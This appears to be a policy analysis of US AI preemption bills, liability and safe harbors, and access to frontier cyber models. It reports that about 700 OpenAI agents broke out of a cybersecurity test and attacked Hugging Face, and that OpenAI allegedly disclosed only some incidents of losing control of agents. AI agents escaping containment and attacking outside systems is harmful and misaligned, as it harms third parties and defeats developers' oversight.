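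Preemption would also block future state laws. Bullock worries most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as AI becomes more capable and its risks harder to deny. He supports replacing state rules on frontier safety one for one with strong federal rules, but he thought the June draft would do more harm than good because its preemption went much further than that.

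Preemption would also remove much of the pressure on Congress to act. The June draft copied some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53, and industry negotiates over federal rules in large part because it wants to escape state laws. If Congress overrode those laws in exchange for a voluntary scheme, companies would have little reason to help pass federal duties later. The June draft's three-year limit would have kept some of that pressure, because the states would have regained their powers when it expired. The pressure doesn't show that the state laws are good, since a company may want to escape a bad rule as much as a sound one.

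### The $600 billion estimate

In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), Trevor Wagener, the association's chief economist, estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. He suggested that Congress could use the money to send every adult citizen a $2,500 cheque.

Wagener's estimate includes $39 billion in savings on government contracts. He expects the federal government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years and assumes that preemption would raise AI use among the firms that supply them by 20%. According to CCIA's own research, workers who use AI are 15% more productive, so he multiplies the two percentages to get a 3% saving. That figure is right only if 20 more workers in every hundred start using AI. If 40 in every hundred already do, a 20% rise adds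 only eight, and the saving falls to about $16 billion. The calculation also assumes that contractors pass on all their savings to the government.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue, and it relies on a much larger error. Wagener takes a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, works out the extra output for each year and multiplies it by 17.3%, the share of GDP that the government usually collects. He then credits the whole amount to preemption, which would be correct only if AI added nothing to the economy without preemption. Wagener says only that adoption would "likely slow significantly".

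The calculation should count only the growth that state laws would prevent. If they prevented 5% of it, preemption would bring in about $28 billion. Applying Wagener's assumption about contractors to the whole economy gives a higher figure. If preemption raised AI use by 20%, use without it would be about 83% of the level with it, so state laws would prevent about 17% of the growth, or $94 billion in revenue. This is still a lot of money, but it is a sixth of CCIA's figure, and nobody has shown that the 20% is right.

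The total has also changed a good deal. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener put the benefit at up to $269 billion. He then lowered his estimate of AI's effect on productivity, which cut the projected savings on contracts, and adopted a different growth forecast, which nearly tripled the projected tax revenue.

Even if the estimate were sound, it would not support the bills now before Congress. Wagener estimated what removing all state laws that single out AI would be worth, and he counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. The FRONTIER Act would override only a few of them, and none of the three it targets affects whether an accountant uses a chatbot.

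### Which associations' conduct fits?

CCIA's conduct fits a preemption motive best. The association lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google (CFO Dive), and it was arguing for preemption almost a year before Mythos Preview appeared. It asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, but he signed it. It was also not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act in July, though that is weak evidence. The Chamber's support for a moratorium without accompanying federal rules also suggests a preemption motive, although the Chamber says states should keep enforcing their consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws.

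Neither CCIA nor the Chamber has led the campaign for phased rollout. BSA has, and its record on preemption is mixed. It wants federal law to replace state law on frontier safety, and it has suggested exempting companies from mandatory state duties if they meet a voluntary standard. But it gave up most of the preemption that CCIA and the Chamber wanted, and accepted some mandatory federal duties in exchange for the rest. The partnership it proposes would also displace very little state law, since none of the three state laws decides who gets a model first. The wish to override state law helps explain BSA's positions on disclosure, audits and incident reports, but it explains little about why BSA wants the rollout itself to be voluntary.

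The Cybersecurity Coalition's conduct fits the motive least. In a joint letter it signed in May, the coalition complained about overlapping reporting rules from federal agencies, which preempting state law would not affect.

Trahan's floor will make these motives easier to tell apart. BSA will probably oppose it because a floor leaves stricter state laws in place on the same issues that Congress regulates. That opposition would reveal little about BSA's motives, since it would follow from the principle BSA set out in January. It would reveal more if BSA stopped supporting federal duties for frontier developers once those duties no longer came with preemption.

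## Would a voluntary scheme protect companies from lawsuits?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new audit and disclosure duties on AI developers, but people harmed by a model could still sue its developer. The U.S. House text preserves "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI companies, and most negligence lawsuits rely on such laws. A developer could therefore meet every federal duty and still lose in court. Membership in a voluntary scheme would help only as evidence that the developer had been careful, and stronger protection would require legislation.

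### Ways to sue an AI company

In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation, deceptive practices and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). The complaint concerns ChatGPT, but victims of an AI-assisted break-in could try many of the same claims.

To win a negligence case, the victim must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Under a well-known test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case, a company fails to take reasonable care if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent.

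Under strict product liability, a company pays for harm from a defective product even if it took care. American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. A European Union directive covers software, including AI, as a product and is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

Consumer protection laws ban unfair or deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general can often enforce them without proving that a particular customer lost money. A public nuisance is conduct that interferes with a right the whole community shares, such as safe water.

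Software makers rarely pay for the damage that hackers do through their products. Many of their contracts cap or rule out customers' claims, as David Straite, a lawyer whose firm represents plaintiffs, told Cybersecurity Dive. American courts also tend to reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, the kind most hacks cause. A victim who gets past both obstacles still has to prove which flaw let the attacker in.

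### What an industry standard is worth in court

In 1932, Hand also decided the classic case on industry standards. Two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm that a weather forecast would have helped them avoid. Neither had a working radio, and the owners pointed out that most tug companies did not supply one. The court held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Following common practice is therefore good evidence of care, but a company that does so can still be held liable. A legislature can give that evidence more weight, and the main options for doing so differ in how much the injured person still has to prove.

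| Protection | What happens if the company followed the standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | The jury takes this into account but can still find the company careless | The 1932 tugboat case |
| Presumption | The court assumes the company is not liable unless the injured person proves otherwise | A Texas law on products that meet compulsory federal safety standards |
| Affirmative defence | The company defeats the claim if it proves that it followed the standard | Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law |
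| Immunity | The claim fails even if the company was careless, apart from narrow exceptions | A 2005 federal law that protects vaccine makers in a declared health emergency |

In Texas, the injured person can overturn the presumption by showing, for example, that the federal standard was inadequate. Ohio's law, which applies to lawsuits over data breaches blamed on poor security, does not allow that argument. A business has a defence if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's, and it gets a year to update the programme when the framework changes. A business without such a programme is no worse off than it was before the law. The law does not cover claims for breach of contract.

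Utah passed a similar law in 2021. Connecticut's law that year offered less protection, shielding businesses with a good programme only from punitive damages, much as the failed 2012 Senate bill would have done.

Ohio's defence may be less useful than it sounds. NIST's framework has no pass mark, so it could take a trial to decide whether a programme "reasonably conforms" to it. The law also protects the business that was hacked, not the developer of the AI model the hacker used.

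### What protection does to incentives

Suppose a $20 million precaution, such as a better barrier between a model under test and the internet, cuts expected harm from $50 million to $20 million. A company that has to pay for all the harm would buy the precaution, because it saves $30 million in damages. A company that expects to pay for only half, because some victims never sue and others cannot prove their case, would save $15 million and would not buy it.

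A safe harbor can fix this or make it worse, depending on what a company must do to qualify. The table shows the company's total cost in millions of dollars.

| What the company expects | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To pay for all the harm | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| To pay for half the harm | 25 | 30 | No |
| To pay for half, or nothing if it takes the precaution | 25 | 20 | Yes |
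| To pay nothing if it meets a $1 million standard that omits the precaution | 1 | 21 | No |
| To pay nothing in any case | 0 | 20 | No |

In the third row, a safe harbor leads a company to buy a precaution that it would otherwise skip. Victims as a group are slightly better off too, because they bear $20 million of uncompensated harm, compared with $25 million (half of $50 million) without the safe harbor. Negligence law is already meant to produce this result, since a careful company should owe nothing. A good safe harbor therefore mainly lets the company read the rule in advance instead of guessing what a jury will think.

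The fourth row is the dangerous case, because a company protected by the standard has no financial reason to do anything the standard leaves out, and a standard for AI could be missing a lot within a year. BSA's rollout plan would be a poor basis for a safe harbor. Its 23 points cover how the partnership should run and which organisations should get access, but not how a developer should test, contain or monitor a model, so a law that rewarded developers for taking part would reward almost no precautions.

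### The dispute over software liability

The US government proposed a bargain of this kind for ordinary software in March 2023. President Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy called for a law that would stop software makers from using contracts to escape liability, set a standard of care, and provide a safe harbor for companies that took reasonable measures, according to Lawfare. Under the strategy, the safe harbor should draw on guidance such as NIST's Secure Software Development Framework and "must evolve over time", according to Nextgov's *Tech trade group leery of new regulations proposed in Biden's cyber strategy* (2023).

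The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), another large technology association, objected the next day. John Miller, its general counsel, questioned whether bigger companies were cutting corners and disliked any interference with private contracts. He told reporters that the safe harbor might ease some of his concerns, but he thought distorting market incentives could backfire. ITI did not reject the bargain outright, but it wanted the legal protection more than the duty attached to it.

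BSA's members make business software, so they were among the obvious targets for liability. BSA (2023) nevertheless called the strategy "a thoughtful path" on the day it came out and did not mention liability. NYU's *Bugs in the Software Liability Debate* (2023) found the trade groups' response surprisingly muted and suggested that they might be accepting some form of liability. BSA's silence might also mean that its members disagreed, or that they doubted Congress would act.

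Some people in the industry welcomed the plan. Chris Wysopal, who had co-written the 2002 draft rules on disclosing vulnerabilities, told Nextgov that holding software makers accountable would be worth the difficulty. He wanted a concrete list of the activities that would earn protection. His company, Veracode, sells software testing and could expect more business from the plan. Another article in Lawfare also argued that vendors should bear more of the cost, but said lawsuits were probably not the best method. It recommended instead expanding an earlier executive order and making vendors disclose how they develop their software.

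The proposal never became law. The law firm Pillsbury had advised companies to expect the government to act first through federal purchasing rules, which did not need approval from Congress. A year later, officials were still studying the options. The White House's *ONCD Aims to Incentivize Secure Coding Practices to Protect All Software Users* (2024) describes a symposium where they discussed liability with law professors.

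The Trump administration then abandoned the purchasing route by dropping stricter security requirements for the government's software suppliers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reads the administration's March 2026 cyber strategy as a departure from the plan to shift liability to developers. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) promises to "address liability", but in a sentence about reducing the burden of regulation, so it probably means less liability for companies.

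Software makers therefore kept their contracts and got no safe harbor. That suits them well enough, because a safe harbor does little for a company that seldom loses in court. They should want one more as lawsuits become more likely to succeed, which seems to be happening in AI.

### Liability in the AI bills

In January, BSA suggested a narrow form of legal protection, a "safe harbor from state transparency obligations" for companies that meet a voluntary federal standard. It would spare a developer from state penalties for failing to publish information the state requires, but a hospital could still sue that developer after an attack.

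The FRONTIER Act goes much further, but it would protect a different group, the verifiers who judge the largest developers' safeguards. They would be immune from claims over any catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The victim would have to prove that misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. A bank that lost $2 billion could not sue the verifier even if the verifier had lied. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the 2005 law that protects vaccine makers.

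There is a case for protecting verifiers from lawsuits, because a verifier that earned a modest fee and risked a billion-dollar lawsuit would struggle to find insurance. But the protection also removes one reason for verifiers to be strict. They would still have another under the bill, because a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored.

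Developers would get no such immunity. A good report from a verifier would help them in a negligence case, as any evidence of care does, but a bad one could be very damaging. They would have to publish a redacted copy of each report within 30 days, which injured people and their lawyers could use to look for evidence.

Other proposals would make developers easier to sue. A bill from Republican U.S. Senator Marsha Blackburn would make developers of AI systems and businesses that use them liable, create a federal right to sue, and limit the contract terms that companies use to avoid paying. It would hold developers to a negligence standard for harms they could reasonably foresee, according to the law firm Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. Mondaq reports that it generally preserves existing common law, the judge-made law that includes negligence.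 The bill's liability rules resemble two of the three elements of Biden's strategy, the standard of care and the limits on contracts, but they apply to AI products, not software in general.

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were discussing a duty of care in September, which the commerce secretary could enforce by asking developers for proof that they had taken reasonable steps. In October, a House Democrat proposed a draft bill to help people harmed by AI sue its developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Such bills will have a better chance once Democrats control both chambers.

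The associations made their clearest statement on a duty to prevent harm in May 2025, when BSA, NetChoice, CCIA and others wrote to New York's legislative leaders to oppose an early version of the state's frontier AI law. They objected that it would impose a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime" on developers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025). ITI's complaints in 2023 suggest that parts of the industry oppose both rules before release and the usual alternative, liability afterwards. Having neither would leave victims to bear most of the losses.

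### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

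The complaint, on which no court has ruled, alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

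The possible penalty depends on how a judge counts violations. If each of the 80 incidents counted once, each defendant would owe at most about $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But California courts can count every misleading message to the public as a violation, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million under that method in a case about surgical implants. The court orders could matter more than the money, since a judge would be setting safety requirements for a leading AI developer without any AI statute.

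A coordinated rollout would not have helped OpenAI here. The partnership that BSA proposes would decide who gets a model before general release, but these agents escaped during the company's own testing. OpenAI was already restricting access to its strongest cybersecurity models at the time. A safe harbor like Ohio's would not have helped either, because it applies to data breach claims against the business that was breached. If OpenAI used its reply as a legal defence, that defence would resemble the tug owners' argument that nobody else carried radios.

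### When volunteering adds to the risk

Part of California's case rests on statements OpenAI chose to make. Bonta claims that its promises about safety and security were deceptive, which would be much harder to argue against a company that had promised nothing. American regulators have used this approach for years. In 2020, for example, the videoconferencing company Zoom settled with the Federal Trade Commission over its claims about encryption. A company can leave a voluntary scheme whenever it likes, but a state can sue it if it advertises its membership and ignores the scheme's terms.

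If companies can be sued for breaking promises made under a voluntary scheme, the scheme has more force than critics who call it toothless allow. But the risk of a lawsuit also encourages vague promises. A lawyer protecting a developer will advise it to promise "appropriate" safeguards rather than a specific test by a specific date, and a scheme full of such promises would be hard to enforce.

Early access also creates a legal risk for the defenders who receive it. A software maker that scans its code with a frontier model may find several thousand serious flaws and be unable to fix most of them right away. If an attacker uses one of them, the victim's lawyers will ask for the list of known flaws. A company often has a reasonable excuse for a flaw it didn't know about, but it is hard to justify leaving one unfixed for six months after finding it. A cautious company might therefore scan less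 of its code or write less down, which would defeat the purpose of early access.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that the liability protections in the 2015 information-sharing law make trusted collaboration possible, and companies could reasonably want the same for lists of flaws found by AI. But Congress can protect the reports without protecting the conduct they describe. It could stop victims from using a company's shared findings in court and still let them sue if the company had left a dangerous flaw open for a year. This would encourage companies to share findings candidly, whereas immunity for the flaw itself would remove a reason to repair it.

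### What the associations have asked for

The Chamber of Commerce has the longest record of asking for protection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019) published a letter in which a coalition complained that industry often ends up "holding the liability bag" when foreign governments and criminals attack. The coalition backed the Cyber SAFETY Act, a bill that would have extended a safe harbor to state-of-the-art cybersecurity. In their joint letter of May 2026, the associations asked Congress to renew the 2015 information-sharing law. BSA added its request about state transparency duties.

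In November the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, attacked a Senate telecommunications bill in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, saying the bill would limit major technology firms' liability and states' power to act against them. This is an opponent's description, and it does not show that BSA or the Chamber asked for the bill.

BSA does not ask for immunity, a safe harbor or any other relief from lawsuits in its rollout paper. The closest it comes is promising that the partnership would give developers "greater clarity around risk management". BSA may expect members to cite the partnership's approval in court, or it may plan to ask for protection once the partnership exists. Asking in September would have been poor timing, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. But this is speculation, and the paper seems poorly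 suited to such a plan because most of BSA's members would receive the models rather than build them. Those members would most need protection for flaws they had found but not yet fixed, while the safe harbor BSA requested in January was for paperwork.

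## Does priority access favour established firms?

For most of BSA's members, the rules for choosing who receives a model matter more than the law on developers' liability. Priority access, the right to use a model before its general release, is commercially valuable even if a partnership grants it only for security reasons. A security company that gets a model early can improve its products, advertise its access and win customers. It also builds a record that helps it qualify for the next model. Newcomers have no such record, which is one source of incumbent advantage.

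### How a place on the list becomes an advantage

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. He cited air travel, where the federal licensing board had not approved a new major airline since 1938. Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in 1983 that a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Suppose a rule adds $1 to the cost of each product a large firm sells and $3 to a small rival's. If the market price then rises by $2, the large firm makes $1 more on every sale and the rival makes $1 less.

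Stigler was writing about government power, which a voluntary partnership does not have. But a partnership could have a similar effect, even unintentionally, if it controlled a tool that competitors need. Two equally skilled security firms might each have found 100 serious flaws and be competing for one remaining place. The winner then finds 300 more with the restricted model, while the loser finds 100 more with public tools. When the next model appears, the winner has found 400 flaws and the loser 200. BSA's criteria include a "demonstrated track record" of defensive work (IM.MI-1) and experience with advanced tools (CA.TC-1), so an honest panel would choose the same firm again, this time by a wide margin.

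Companies already treat access as a selling point. Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, told the company's reseller and consulting partners that they would benefit from its "knowledge, access and expertise" (CRN, *CrowdStrike Providing Massive ‘Benefit’ To Partners With Access To Frontier AI Models*, 2026). CrowdStrike belonged to both Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. In Constellation Research's *Cybersecurity vendors ride Mythos-inspired spending wave*, Nikesh Arora, who runs Palo Alto Networks, credits Mythos with getting chief executives interested in security after he had tried for eight years, and they now ask him how to get access.

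The value of this access is less clear. At the same event, Zaitsev said that an older public model could do "virtually everything" Mythos could when CrowdStrike paired it with the right harness, the software that directs a model and checks its output. He also called Mythos slow and expensive, and said that 20% to 80% of its findings were false alarms, depending on the harness. If he is right, a company like CrowdStrike gains less from early access than its marketing implies. A small team that cannot build a good harness would gain more, and so would an unskilled attacker.

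### Three applicants

To help judge BSA's criteria, the table gives plausible answers from three hypothetical applicants: a security vendor with 20,000 corporate customers, a team of three that maintains an open-source encryption library, and a regional utility that supplies water to 200,000 people.

| BSA's question | Security vendor | Research team | Water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised certifications (ST.TU-3) | Several | None | Probably none |
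| Ability to prevent unintended access (ST.TU-5) | Strong controls, but many employees | Few formal controls, but only three people | Weak, especially if contractors run its computers |
| Skill with advanced security tools (CA.TC-1) | High | High | Low |
| Scale, resources and maturity (CA.OC-1) | Ample | Very limited | Limited |
| Experience of getting flaws fixed with others (CA.CC-1) | Extensive | Extensive | Little |
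| People and organisations that rely on it (IM.SR-2) | Millions, easy to document | Perhaps millions, hard to document | 200,000 |
| Benefit to outsiders (IM.PB-1) | Likely, mostly to its customers | Likely, to everyone who uses the library | Small |

The vendor gives the safest answer to nearly every question. Its advantage on certifications comes mostly from spreading the cost over thousands of customers, and has little to do with skill. ISO 27001, a common certification, requires an outside auditor to check how an organisation manages information security. For three volunteers, that audit might cost more than they raise in a year. The vendor can also easily say how many people depend on it, because it can count its customers. The research team may protect just as many people, but its library sits inside other companies' products and nobody tells the team who uses it.

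BSA's wording allows a more generous reading. CA.OC-1 covers only the scale and resources "necessary" to improve defences meaningfully, and three people may be enough to repair one library. IM.SR-2 refers to significant numbers "or types" of users, so a panel could decide that a town's water supply matters more than a larger number of office workers. A cautious panel still has a reason to prefer the vendor. If the vendor leaked the model, the panel could point to the vendor's certificates, but if three people without certificates leaked it, the panel would have to defend choosing them.

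Refusing the utility would probably be right. It has nobody who could use the model well, and giving it direct access would create another way for the model to leak.

Several other provisions favour the smaller applicants. Under PD.AC-1, the partnership should consider how to remove barriers such as cost, but only for "otherwise qualified" organisations. This would help a team that cannot afford the model, but not one that has already failed to qualify for lack of resources. The research team's best argument is PD.AC-2, under which the partnership should support work on open-source software. However, the partnership could also satisfy PD.AC-2 by paying a large vendor to scan the library, which might leave the maintainers with more reports and no better tools.

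PD.TR-3 would require a clear explanation for each refusal. A refused team could use the explanation to correct a mistake or find a sponsor, but it would have no right of appeal. The rule for removing systems from scope probably matters most, because it limits how long any favouritism can last. A three-month advantage for established firms is a nuisance to a start-up, but one that lasts through several models could put it out of business.

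### Access through security platforms

If AI security tools were rolled out through existing security platforms, as BSA wants, the utility could buy a product that uses the model on its behalf. At least three BSA members that sell such platforms (Cisco, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks) were launch partners in Glasswing.

There is a good security reason for this route. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is greatest when a user can prompt the model directly. If a product returns only a patch or an alert, a malicious customer has much less chance of getting the model to write an exploit. In August Anthropic began working with security companies to add Mythos 5 to their products. Many of these companies had already built products on its public models. A start-up could also register its interest, but it would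 be competing with companies that already had products and customers.

BSA members with Glasswing places did not need a new partnership to get in. Published criteria would do more for members that Anthropic had not chosen, and might also help outsiders who now have to guess what a developer wants. The platform goal, by contrast, would make established sellers the usual way to get the technology, and could make a joint delay harder to defend under the Collaboration Act's "exclusive purpose" test.

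### Who got in, and how the door widened

CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, three of the largest security companies, were among Glasswing's eleven launch partners. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, was the only non-profit. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use of the model. After that, it would charge $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. Running Mythos costs about 25 times as much as running smaller models, according to IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, so price could exclude defenders even if no panel had refused them access.

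Later in April Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations. The White House objected, partly because it feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them without slowing government use, according to *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*, a newsletter article that relays The Wall Street Journal's account. In June Anthropic expanded access to about 150 more organisations, bringing in industries that the original group had largely missed, including power, water and health care. It said then that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

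In August Anthropic let customers on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with Mythos 5, and set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. The October programme opened the model to individuals, including open-source maintainers and independent researchers, but only in Defense, the lowest of its three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out more specific admission rules than BSA's, and they are in some ways more favourable to small applicants.

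A company's in-house team that wants the middle tier, Red Team, can submit an ISO 27001 certificate or show that it has paid outsiders to report flaws for at least a year. A small testing firm without the usual industry credentials can qualify with two certified testers, evidence of recent work and a business registration at least a year old. Applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days.

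The three hypothetical applicants would do better here than under a strict reading of BSA's list. The researchers could each get Defense access by proving their identity and describing their work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The utility could get it too, if it met basic rules on logins and access keys. It could also apply for an Anthropic programme that sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure, which is closer to what it needs (Anthropic 2026). The vendor could get a higher tier but would need separate approval for each product it sold. Anthropic can be more generous in the Defense tier because its blocks still stop most simulated attacks, whereas BSA's criteria would govern the riskier period before general release.

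One rule strongly favours the early entrants. Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized, the tier with the fewest restrictions. A new applicant for that tier must show that it has authority to test critical systems, explain what it cannot do in the Red Team tier, and wait for a review with no target date. Operating critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. Glasswing members had already met security requirements, and many would no doubt have qualified anyway. Still, a company that Anthropic chose in April gets this access in October without having to apply, as a similar outside company must.

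OpenAI let individuals in much sooner. In April it planned to reach thousands of vetted individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*. In May it offered its most permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI says in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it works with security vendors because they can turn a model's abilities into protection for customers.

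The partners OpenAI named included Cisco and Intel, but also much younger firms such as Semgrep and Socket, so working through vendors doesn't have to mean working only with very large companies. GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly refused fewer requests than GPT-5.5 and was not meant to be much more capable, which limited what those without access missed. Selected maintainers of important open-source projects could also get OpenAI's code-scanning service, subject to conditions.

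### The complaints

Madhavi Singh made the main antitrust case against Glasswing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. She warned that it might be an illegal group boycott, since the members shared information and a powerful tool while smaller security firms got neither. She argued that Google could secure its browser before its rivals could secure theirs, and that outsiders did not know how Anthropic had decided which companies counted as critical. Mozilla, a much smaller rival, also used the model early, which weakens her browser example. But her point about unexplained criteria is fair, and BSA makes a similar complaint.

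Singh suggested that the members ask the Justice Department to review the arrangement. The department could examine how long the exclusivity lasted and how the members would avoid using the model to improve their commercial products. Avoiding such use would be hard to reconcile with BSA's platform goal.

Others worried about companies that would never get access. Techvera, which manages technology for other businesses, argued that most mid-sized companies in regulated industries would be left out, and offered its own services as the solution. Simulint's *Would Palo Alto Exist in a Glasswing World?* asks whether a newcomer like the early Palo Alto Networks could still succeed. That is the right worry about incumbent advantage but the hardest to check, because nobody can count the companies that never got started. The market analysts ABI Research thought that starting with the largest companies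 was practical but would widen existing gaps in market power.

Reactions among independent developers and maintainers were more mixed. The developer Simon Willison saw the case for a large effort to get ahead of the coming flood of flaws, but noted that the arrangement was bad news for people who were not trusted partners. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* welcomed the project as help for overstretched maintainers, and $2.5 million of Anthropic's donations went to security groups through the foundation. The maintainers who asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly were complaining about the pace of reports rather than about access.

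Institutions outside the United States had less say. The law firm CMS, citing Politico, wrote in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that the EU had largely been left out of the early discussions and that it was unclear whether the European Commission's AI Office had access to the model. ABI Research also thought the project largely excluded governments. The June expansion covered organisations in more than 15 countries, but the US government's directive later that month cut off foreigners' access to Mythos 5.

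### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's position

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American non-profit that defends civil liberties online, objects mainly to governments deciding who may use these models. EFF argued that the June export controls kept security teams from using the best tools while attackers had models nearly as good. It compared them with the controls on encryption software that it fought in the 1990s, when courts came to treat code as speech. It also blamed Anthropic for feeding public anxiety by calling Mythos too dangerous to release. EFF accepts that real risks may justify limited rules, as long as they are "rational and evenhanded".

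Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) argued in *EFF to Lawmakers* that any new legislation should stop AI companies from taking unreasonable risks with public security, and that better isolation and monitoring could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face attack. EFF would consider law on how developers test their models but distrusts limits on who can use them, while BSA wants to limit who can use them early and wants very little law.

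In testimony to a House subcommittee in June, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, Guariglia (2026) argued that as AI makes searching easier, different people will more often find the same flaw independently, so keeping flaws secret becomes less valuable and fixing them becomes more so. He was criticising spy agencies that hoard flaws for their own use, but his argument also bears on priority access. If outsiders are likely to find the same flaws anyway, a rule that makes honest outsiders wait for access holds back reports that some of them would have made.

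### Why a short list may still be right

Early access has to exclude most people or it is just a release. Every organisation with access is also another place from which the model can leak. If each has an independent chance *p* of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak among *n* organisations is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose *p*, the chance that any one organisation leaks, is 0.1%, an invented figure. The chance of a leak is then about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 63% with 1,000. Admitting a vendor with 20,000 customers adds one possible source of a leak, while admitting all its customers would add 20,000. This is the best argument for favouring large vendors, and it does not depend on protecting them from competition. CrowdStrike's move in August to offer its AI security service to small businesses through distributors (CrowdStrike, 2026) shows how far a vendor can reach,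 although the service began without Mythos.

The argument has limits because a company with thousands of employees is probably more likely to leak than a team of three, so *p* is not the same for everyone. Anthropic deals with this by capping approved users at 75 in its Red Team tier and 25 in Specialized, which controls the risk without favouring larger firms. Vendors also leave some needs unmet. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities need public money and outside expertise as well as access. Aspen Digital criticises the US government for concentrating on restricting models rather than helping such organisations defend themselves.

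Binding rules can favour established firms too. A law that costs every company $1 million a year to obey would take 0.01% of revenue from a firm with sales of $10 billion and 5% from one with sales of $20 million. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to require developers, companies that host or deploy models, and even users to secure the systems they control. The Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI good reason to ask for this, but OpenAI could also bear the cost more easily than a small hosting company. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for the largest developers.

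Security researchers could also suffer. Ten state bills on frontier AI contain no legal protection for research done with AI, according to Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). One of them, in Michigan, would require large developers to plan for attacks "assisted by a foundation model". The bills regulate only developers, but a nervous developer might block an unknown researcher whose work looks like an attack while serving a well-known company that does the same work. Whether a scheme entrenches incumbents therefore depends more on its terms than on whether it is voluntary. BSA's partnership does not give rejected applicants the right to challenge the decision before an independent reviewer, but a statute could.

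### Telling security from protection

A criterion that keeps out competitors may still be a good security measure. Large technology companies have faced similar suspicion when they cited security as a reason not to open their platforms to rivals. Landis, Bietti and Park (2025) examined that security argument in European antitrust cases. According to a Lawfare article on the same research, companies have strong incentives to exaggerate such risks, though some are real. How a partnership and its members behave would be better evidence of their motives than the reasons they give.

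| What to look at | If security is the main reason | If protection is the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Small applicants with equally good safeguards get in about as often as large ones | Small applicants fail more often despite equal safeguards |
| Proof of trustworthiness | The panel accepts other evidence in place of certificates | The panel insists on certificates that established firms already hold |
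| End of the early phase | Members accept general release once equivalent models appear | Members ask for extensions |
| Each new model | Members have to qualify again | Members keep their places automatically |
| Decisions about competitors | Companies step aside | Companies judge their rivals' applications |

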